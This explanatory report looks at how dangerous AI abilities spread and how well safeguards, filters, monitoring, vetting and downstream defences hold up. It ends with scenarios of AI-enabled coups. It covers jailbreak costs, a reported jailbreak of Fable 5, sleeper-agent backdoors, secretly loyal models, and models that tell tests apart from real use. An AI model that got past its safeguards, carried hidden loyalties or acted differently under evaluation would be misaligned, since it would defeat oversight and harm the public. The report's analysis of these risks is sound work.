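Lack of skill is a bigger obstacle, though less of one than it used to be. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing power, the model worked out what the fixes repaired and built an attack that could read the files of anyone who opened a particular web page. The researchers were specialists who knew what to ask for. A criminal would also have to get victims to open the page and make money from the stolen files.

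### The current lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights came out. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on its release on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

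Epoch AI used its capability index to find an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a similar lag from METR's time horizons. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) looked only at hacking. The AISI analysis updated the institute's July estimate.

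| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking benchmarks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
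| AISI, December | Three newer simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The estimates differ partly because open-weight models come closer to closed models on some kinds of test than on others. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. Open-weight models also have more trouble catching up on long attacks than on short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of AISI's 32-step network and then stalled. AISI gives the comparison on long tests less weight because it has fewer of them.

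A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimated that the time horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months. At that pace, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's more recent figures suggest, the same lag means they can handle tasks 2.3 times as long.

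The difference was especially large in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome into attacks. The best closed models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 never did, although it completed an attack on the small simulated network in one of ten attempts.

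But that gap soon narrowed. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks nearly as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but American government testers rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

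Defenders therefore seem to have about 4–7 months between a new hacking ability appearing in a closed model and appearing in one that anyone can download. This lag shows no clear trend, as AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from 3 months to 4. The figures exclude models that companies keep to themselves, so the lag behind the best models in existence is longer.

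### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. It said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

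| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the new model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The model still gained 48 percentage points on its predecessor, compared with the 57 it would have gained without filtering, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. Outsiders can't check this because Moonshot hasn't published the unfiltered version.

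Two things probably explain the small effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, so it probably retained whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Exploiting a flaw also depends heavily on ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and testing guesses about it. A company that wants its model to be excellent at programming can't remove those skills.

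Filtering may work better when dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from useful knowledge, and when developers do it from the start. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material on biological threats from the pretraining data. Their small models knew much less about the subject, did about as well on everything else, and resisted a substantial amount of retraining. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool might find it.

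A skilled team can also restore hacking ability to a model. Alibaba Security AGI Lab's *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes how the lab generated artificial data and used it in several stages of further training to make a specialised security model. A state could do this, but few criminals could.

Moonshot only partly achieved its aim. On its own test, the released version scored below DeepSeek's model, which attackers could already download, while the unfiltered version would have scored above it. But on AISI's three newer networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The release therefore advanced what open-weight models can do in complete attacks, though not with single flaws.

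### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer's model learns to imitate how the stronger model behaves on those kinds of question, but the developer doesn't get the stronger model's weights. The developer needs a capable model to start from, computing power to train it, and a way to keep its accounts open while sending millions of requests. Distillation therefore helps rival AI companies far more than it directly helps criminals, but criminals benefit if a rival publishes the resulting model.

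On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation about Moonshot's use of Anthropic's Fable model. Forkast noted that Anthropic had already complained about some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

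Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Companies do routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models, and the complaint about fraudulent accounts is about deception rather than the technique.

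Reuters also reported disagreement over how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody outside these companies can measure its contribution, because that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers.

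Hacking ability provides some indirect evidence about how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. The Decoder pointed out that Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks fits the charge that Moonshot distilled Fable. If Fable refused to build attacks, its answers would contain little for Moonshot to copy. But Moonshot's score on its own hacking test then rose from 33% to 81% within about three months. The company attributes the new model's general improvement to much more reinforcement learning. A program can check whether an attack works, so a developer can train this skill without copying another model's answers. Distillation probably helped Chinese companies catch up in general, but it is a less convincing explanation for their models' hacking ability, so stopping it might do little to delay the spread of that ability.

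### Stealing the model or the method

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model. Both need similar hardware, but the thief gets the capabilities months earlier.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues listed 38 ways to attack a company for its weights. They defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

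| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or company insider | 10 people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top state agency on a highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

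*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, concluded that no company could then reach level 5, the highest of its five security levels, and that doing so would probably take about five years and help from national security agencies. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to stop criminal gangs, terrorists and most insiders. It explicitly excluded states that target the company specifically and its most sophisticated insiders, so it was not claiming level 4. Outsiders can't verify any company's level, because a full description of its defences would help attackers.

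No leading company seems to have publicly confirmed the theft of its best model, though spies would try to keep such a theft secret. Weights have leaked without espionage. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

The size of the files helps defenders somewhat. Copying 1.4 terabytes takes about 31 hours at 100 megabits per second, or 13 days if the company limits outgoing traffic to a tenth of that speed. Such a limit doesn't protect training methods, which may fit into a few pages or an employee's memory. In January 2026, a US jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese firms. Someone who steals a method still needs chips, data and experienced staff to use it, so a state or a rival company would benefit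 but a terrorist group almost certainly wouldn't.

RAND's levels also assume that an attack of a given quality takes a certain number of skilled people. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network for $168. This suggests that a small group with such a model might manage attacks that used to take a large one, though nobody was defending that network.

### Reinvention and falling costs

Even perfect security wouldn't prevent others from making the same discovery. OpenAI kept the method behind its first reasoning model secret when it released the model in September 2024. DeepSeek released an open-weight model with a comparable score 130 days later, by Raschka's count, and published its own method. Knowing that something is possible helps developers a lot, because they can spend money on it with more confidence.

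Training costs are still a barrier, but they fall quickly. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold each year. If a model cost $300 million to train and that cost fell threefold a year, a second developer could train an equivalent for $100 million after one year, $33 million after two and $11 million after three. At $11 million, many companies and most governments could afford it, but an ordinary criminal gang could not.

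The cost of using a model falls faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Applied to the $168 break-in, this gives:

- Now: $168
- After one year: $168 ÷ 13 = about $13
- After two years: $13 ÷ 13 = about $1

At $1 each, an attacker with $10,000 could make 10,000 attempts instead of about 60. There are several reasons to doubt that real attacks will follow this path:

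- **The target changes.** A benchmark keeps the same questions, while a company repairs flaws and replaces old machines. An attack that costs $1 in 2028 may work only on networks that haven't changed since 2026.
- **Cheap models may not manage long attacks.** On short hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But on the 32-step network, the cheaper model didn't get nearly as far.
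- **Computing may be a small part of the bill.** If a gang spends $10,000 on staff, fake identities and money laundering for each attack, reducing the computing cost from $168 to $1 saves less than 2%.
- **The $168 model had no safeguards.** The date when a comparable model becomes freely available therefore matters more than the rate at which it gets cheaper.

The cost could also fall faster than the average. The same break-in cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, released two months before GPT-6.2 Astra. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the drop in cost between the two models would have taken more than four months. However, two models on one network are too few to establish a trend.

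### Whether to publish the weights

Open-weight models have advantages. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and a developer can build on it without worrying that its owner will change it, raise the price or withdraw it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, which has too few speakers to interest most commercial developers. Mozilla put September's best open-weight model three points behind the leading closed one, at 60% of the price. Competition like this puts pressure on frontier companies to charge less.

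Safety researchers benefit too, because some experiments require changing a model's weights or examining its internal workings. Security teams can use open-weight models to find flaws in their own systems, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge while criticising GLM-5.3's weak safeguards. Open release also spreads power. If only three companies had the most capable AI, everyone else would depend on their decisions and on the governments that regulate them.

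The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. If a company later finds that the model helps people make weapons, it can only publish a safer version and hope that dangerous users choose it. A company that holds weights back can still publish them later, which is a good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay like this affects most users very little, since they can use the hosted version in the meantime, but it helps only if defenders use the time to prepare.

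If every company publishes a model slightly more capable than the last, the total danger can grow a great deal without any one company being clearly responsible. Developers often say their release adds little because a similar model is already available, and that may be true of each release on its own.

The balance also depends on the type of harm, since defenders can repair software much faster than they can produce a vaccine. For most models, the benefits of open release probably outweigh the risks. The argument for withholding weights is strongest for a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, because a few months' lead wouldn't give defenders enough time and one successful attack could kill millions.

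## Judging how well safeguards and defences work

A company that hosts a model can protect it in layers by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts, and giving vetted users special access. Other defences, such as repairing software, work no matter where an attacker got help.

### Refusals and the price of a jailbreak

Training a model to refuse stops people who simply ask for something dangerous, but a persistent user can often find a jailbreak, meaning any technique that gets past the safeguards. The training adds almost nothing to running costs, though the model sometimes refuses honest users whose questions resemble harmful ones.

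In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured how hard it is to jailbreak four leading models. It ran several hundred thousand prompts built from known kinds of jailbreak, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. It then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

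| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every field tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The test covered refusals and filters together, so it doesn't show which layer stopped the attacks. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, but for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Even $14,000 is not much for a criminal gang, and once someone finds a jailbreak, others can copy it until the company blocks it.

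AISI also found that one model took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The British government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time rose from minutes to several hours, but testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tried. The extra time would put off casual users but not determined ones.

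Attackers can also choose which model to attack. Stronger safeguards on Fable 5 do little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $24. Safeguards matter most for abilities that only the best-protected models have.

### What filters cost honest users

Filters called classifiers can catch a request that the main model has been tricked into answering. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with very strict classifiers, which blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but thought misuse could be catastrophic.

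Anthropic describes the strictness as a "safety margin": a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A wide margin blocks many honest people because malicious requests are so rare. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests:

- Malicious requests: 100, of which the filter blocks 99
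- Honest requests: 9,999,900, of which it blocks about 100,000

The filter would block about 1,000 honest requests for each malicious one, and one malicious request would still get through.

Even Fable 5's filters could be bypassed. Three days after the release, the US government barred non-citizens from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version without the safeguards, which Anthropic offers only to trusted organisations. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says the government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable search for software flaws. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models gave just as much help.

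Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic admitted that the filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine programming. After almost three weeks without the model, honest users got back a more restrictive version.

Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI, at first without telling users, so someone who got a poor answer couldn't know that a safeguard was the reason. After complaints, the company apologised and made those limits visible (Fortune, 2026). Visible limits are fairer, but they also let an attacker see immediately when a jailbreak has failed, which makes it easier to improve the next attempt.

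### Watching accounts

Filters mostly check one request or conversation at a time, so an attacker may get past them by splitting a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces. To catch this, a company needs records that connect the pieces. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic keeps data for 30 days to find new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests. Honest users lose some privacy as a result, which businesses with confidential records may find hard to accept. Anthropic says it logs every time a person looks at the data, doesn't train new models on it and almost always deletes it after 30 days.

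A month may be too short to catch a patient attacker, and a banned customer can open another account or buy access from a reseller. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic accused Alibaba of trying to extract the abilities of its model Claude through almost 29 million exchanges. Monitoring evidently detected the campaign, but only after far more exchanges than the few hundred that someone planning a single attack might need.

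Independent tests provide much less evidence about this layer. FAR.AI's figures show how hard it is to get a dangerous answer, but not whether the company would later identify the person who asked.

### Access for vetted users

Some abilities are useful to defenders but too dangerous to offer everyone. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest hacking models so they can find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI's trusted-access scheme similarly gives approved users help that the public version refuses.

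OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners first, at the US government's request. It called this a short-term step that shouldn't become the long-term default. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that when the standards for approval are unknown, approval may depend on a company's relations with officials as much as on safety.

Vetting keeps out most criminals but also many defenders. A large bank is more likely to be approved than a rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, although either may need the help more. Approving more organisations makes a leak more likely. If each one has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does is about 39% with 50 organisations and 99% with 500. A stolen account is less serious than the theft of a model's weights because the company can close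 it, but a few hours of access might be enough for an attack.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports results from models without their safeguards. The results show roughly what a criminal could gain by getting past the vetting and the safeguards, but not how hard that would be.

### Screening orders for DNA

Most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist suppliers. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for any suspicious order. Screening works whether the buyer learned what to order from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

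The law is patchy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to American rules that would require federally funded researchers, but not private buyers, to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, but EU laws usually take a year or more to pass.

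Screening also has technical gaps. A buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders, and some laboratories have machines that make DNA on site. Suppliers can also miss a dangerous order, as nearly all did in the test Amodei cited. AI can also design proteins that don't closely resemble anything on a screening list. Wittmann and colleagues, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), found that such designs could get past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, but the update helps only where suppliers install it.

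### The race to patch software

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 software flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). That shows how much a rich company can do when it owns the code and pays the engineers.

Flaws get fixed more slowly when whoever finds them has to persuade someone else to make the repair. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) described a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some maintainers may have made repairs that aren't in the ledger,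 and there has been little time to act on recent reports. Still, maintainers have to check each report, write a repair and make sure it doesn't break something else, and many are volunteers.

Until a fix is ready, the list of reported flaws is a target for thieves. Publishing the fix creates another risk, because AI can use the fix to work out how to attack the original flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. An update therefore protects people who install it promptly but may leave everyone else less safe than before.

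### The case for defending downstream

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think governments should put most of their effort into defences like these instead of restricting models. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue roughly as follows:

1. Restrictions buy little time. The core techniques are widely known, and rivals can match a frontier model within months.
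2. Making restrictions last would require ever more control. Governments would have to license models, limit open-weight releases and perhaps restrict where researchers can work.
3. Those controls would fall mainly on people who have done nothing wrong, often before anyone has shown that the feared harm will happen.
4. A defence built on restriction has a single point of failure. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, it could collapse, and a society that had relied on it would be unprepared.
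5. Downstream defences don't depend on where an attack comes from. Better screening, safer software and plans for recovery would also help against attackers who use no AI.

Bernardi and colleagues make a similar case, adding that restrictions become less feasible as more developers build advanced AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is software security. When worms began spreading through the early internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws and got better at issuing updates, and nobody banned computers. Later, automated programs became far better than people at finding certain flaws. Although these programs were freely available, defenders gained from them at least as much as attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

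The two authors admit that the transition was rough, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time, and they call Glasswing important but insufficient. They accept some modest restrictions, such as testing before release, if these give defenders time to prepare. They argue that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while an order to a few AI companies requires only a signature.

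The example is less reassuring in 2026 than it would have been a few years ago. The older tools found flaws, but a person still had to plan and carry out the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra can do all of this on a test network. The older tools were also free to every defender, while only a few vetted users can now get the strongest hacking models. Software is also an unusually favourable case for defence, because a company can send one repair to a billion machines, and nothing equivalent is possible in a pandemic.

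### Is there time to adapt?

Toner agrees that permanent restriction would be ineffective and invasive, but she puts more weight on temporary delay. In her view, governments can plausibly control the frontier, because training the best model takes enormous computing clusters. But the cost of reproducing a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, keeps falling, so governments can't keep control of it. A policy against misuse has to deal with fixed abilities, so the sensible aim is to use the time before they spread.

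She suggests gaining more of that time by delaying open releases of the most dangerous abilities and by forecasting those abilities earlier, for instance through trials of how much AI helps novices in biology. Society should then use the time for large projects, such as rebuilding the security of essential services and developing vaccines that work against many viruses.

Toner warns that this could fail if AI advances very quickly, if several threats arrive together, or if a new technique suddenly makes already-public models much more dangerous. She also doesn't offer it as a solution to loss of control, because people have long experience adapting to malicious users but none living with machines more capable than themselves.

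The speed of AI progress in 2026 makes her plan harder to carry out. When a closed model has gained a new hacking ability, a comparable open-weight model has followed about four to seven months later. That was enough time for Microsoft to fix thousands of flaws at October's rate, but it isn't enough for a hospital to replace its computers or for anyone to develop a universal flu vaccine.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows where AI can shorten the work. Suppose that defenders have 150 days before an ability spreads:

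| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 60 days | 1 day |
| Write and test a fix | 30 days | 2 days |
| Install it everywhere | 180 days | 180 days |
| Total | 270 days | 183 days |
| Time exposed after the ability spreads | 120 days | 33 days |

AI nearly eliminates the first two steps, but the organisation is still exposed for a month because installation takes as long as before. An online service that can install a fix in a day would finish in four days and never be exposed. Defence therefore tends to gain more than attack when defenders get the model first and can install fixes quickly, and when one fix protects many people. Attack gains more when defenders depend on old equipment, scarce staff or clinical trials, or when a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

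Besides lacking time, governments can fail to use the time they have. In 2025 Toner thought the period for adapting to AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun. By January 2026 the United States still had no general requirement to screen DNA orders, even though the method was years old and fairly cheap. A longer delay would not have helped much if officials had used it the same way. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that governments lack competence, but it also counts against relying on their remedy, downstream defence, which needs that competence.

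Despite both arguments, safeguards on hosted models can still be useful. If strict filters delay misuse by five months, and hospitals patch their computers during those months, the filters have helped even if someone eventually gets around them.

### What companies have promised

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. These generally set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will require stronger safeguards. Other commitments followed in 2026:

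| Measure | What it involves | Which danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Stronger safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability | Misuse, for biology and hacking; loss of control, for AI that improves itself |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December | Either, depending on what the auditors check |
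| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Stopping some work on frontier models while the company improved its controls | Loss of control |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November 2026 | Shared limits on capability, with safeguards required before passing each one | Loss of control |

Thresholds led Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards to models that might help people make weapons. But most thresholds are voluntary, and the company that wants to sell a model usually decides whether the model has crossed one. Testing has also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

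The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the year-end deadline for external auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before the standards for those audits are settled. The Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models are not among the six. Audits could still help with models that companies use only internally, which release rules miss. Lawfare points out that some of the most serious future risks might come from these models.

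OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These are specific improvements, and the pauses show that a leading company can stop when it finds a problem. But while 11 days is enough time for engineers to repair a system, hospitals would need longer to prepare for what the next model can do.

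OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, goes further and argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

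It suggests perplexity as the shared measure. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't capture. Ivanov concluded from his figures for open-weight models that capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, though he was unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies.

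In Toner's terms, the proposal targets the frontier, so it wouldn't remove dangerous abilities that models already have. GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical rating for hacking before Altman and Brockman proposed it. A limit could delay new kinds of misuse, but if only the leaders slowed down, it would also shorten the warning defenders get. If open-weight developers were five months behind and kept their pace while the leaders dropped to half speed, they would catch up in ten months, and a new ability might then appear in a downloadable model first. Open-weight developers might also slow down, because they learn partly from the leaders' models, but nobody knows by how much.

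## When the wrong hands are those of a government or an AI company

Restricting access to dangerous AI always leaves some people with access. If companies withhold their strongest models and vet their customers, fewer criminals can use the models, but the companies' executives and the officials with power over the companies still can. Amodei, one of those executives, considers a seizure of power a greater danger than terrorism.

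### How AI could help a few people seize a country

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They argue as follows:

1. Every ruler needs other people. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse orders.
2. AI could replace those people. Armies will feel pressure to automate because their rivals are doing so, and governments will want cheaper services.
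3. The replacements could be loyal to one person. A president might openly insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, or a company's chief executive might secretly build loyalty into systems that the army later buys.
4. A few people could have the best AI to themselves, and use it to plan the takeover and outwit anyone who might stop it.
5. A very small group, or one person, could therefore seize power without persuading many others to help.

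The second step rests on the paper's forecast that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10^23 operations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17, so if AI used computing as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of it. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as an American employee. Even 1 million copies would do the work of about 5 million full-time workers, equal to a quarter of all the people who do research and development worldwide.

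Secret loyalty is the most speculative part. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. But a fixed trigger is much simpler than loyalty to a person, which would have to work in situations nobody had planned for. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that building such loyalty into a major model unnoticed would be very difficult because of the technical work required. If AI did that work on a chief executive's orders, few people would be able to notice, and each generation of loyal models could help build the next.

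Someone could also take over without robots. A head of state could use cheap AI labour to watch opponents, prosecute them selectively and find legal ways around the courts. This seems likely to become possible first, since it needs only software and powers that many governments already have.

Coups have been rare in established democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. Davidson and colleagues reply that a coup may need very little force, since ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. But a force that small succeeds only if no one else resists, and the British or American army might resist. Davidson and colleagues also don't say how many leaders would want to seize power.

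Hadshar told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that existing checks and balances would probably work well at first. But they depend on people who can refuse, investigate or report, so they would weaken as AI took over those people's jobs. A court could still rule against a president, for example, but it would need someone to enforce the ruling.

### From one country to the world

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a country or company with a brief lead in superintelligence might come to dominate without fighting anyone. Before others caught up, it could buy up scarce minerals and power-generation sites, file patents on a huge scale and shape regulations in its own favour.

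A small lead can also grow by itself if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose the size of an economy is 1 divided by the number of years it has left before some limit, and the leader is one year ahead of its rival on the same path:

- When the rival has 10 years left, the leader's economy is 10 ÷ 9 = 1.1 times as large.
- When the rival has 2 years left, it is 2 ÷ 1 = 2 times as large.
- When the rival has 1.1 years left, it is 1.1 ÷ 0.1 = 11 times as large.

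With ordinary exponential growth, a leader one year ahead would stay ahead by the same ratio. No real economy could follow the accelerating curve to its end, so the calculation shows only how a lead could widen without the leader doing anything clever.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that such a regime could last far longer than past dictatorships. Human supporters grow old and change their minds, but a ruler could copy AI supporters unchanged for centuries.

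### The models that companies keep to themselves

The premise that a few people will have exclusive access is already partly true. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. She relied on more than two dozen sources, who did not say how large the gap is. Public results confirm that the gap exists, since Anthropic's mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

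Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would stop criminals from using them, but it would also keep customers and independent researchers from finding out what the models can do. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company was defending its record, but the point is sound, because an internal model is just as useful to a malicious executive as a released one.

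The article does not suggest that anyone has used these models to gain power. Two dozen insiders described the problem to a journalist, so inside knowledge is not yet limited to a tiny group. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow further once AI can do the researchers' jobs. A chief executive could then plausibly restrict the best models to a few people for security reasons.

### Would a lead be decisive?

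All these scenarios assume that somebody gets far enough ahead to overpower everyone else, and there are good reasons to doubt that. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic score almost the same on Epoch AI's index, and the best open-weight models are only a few months behind. A lead of a few months lets a model handle tasks roughly twice as long, which is useful but hardly enough to overpower a country.

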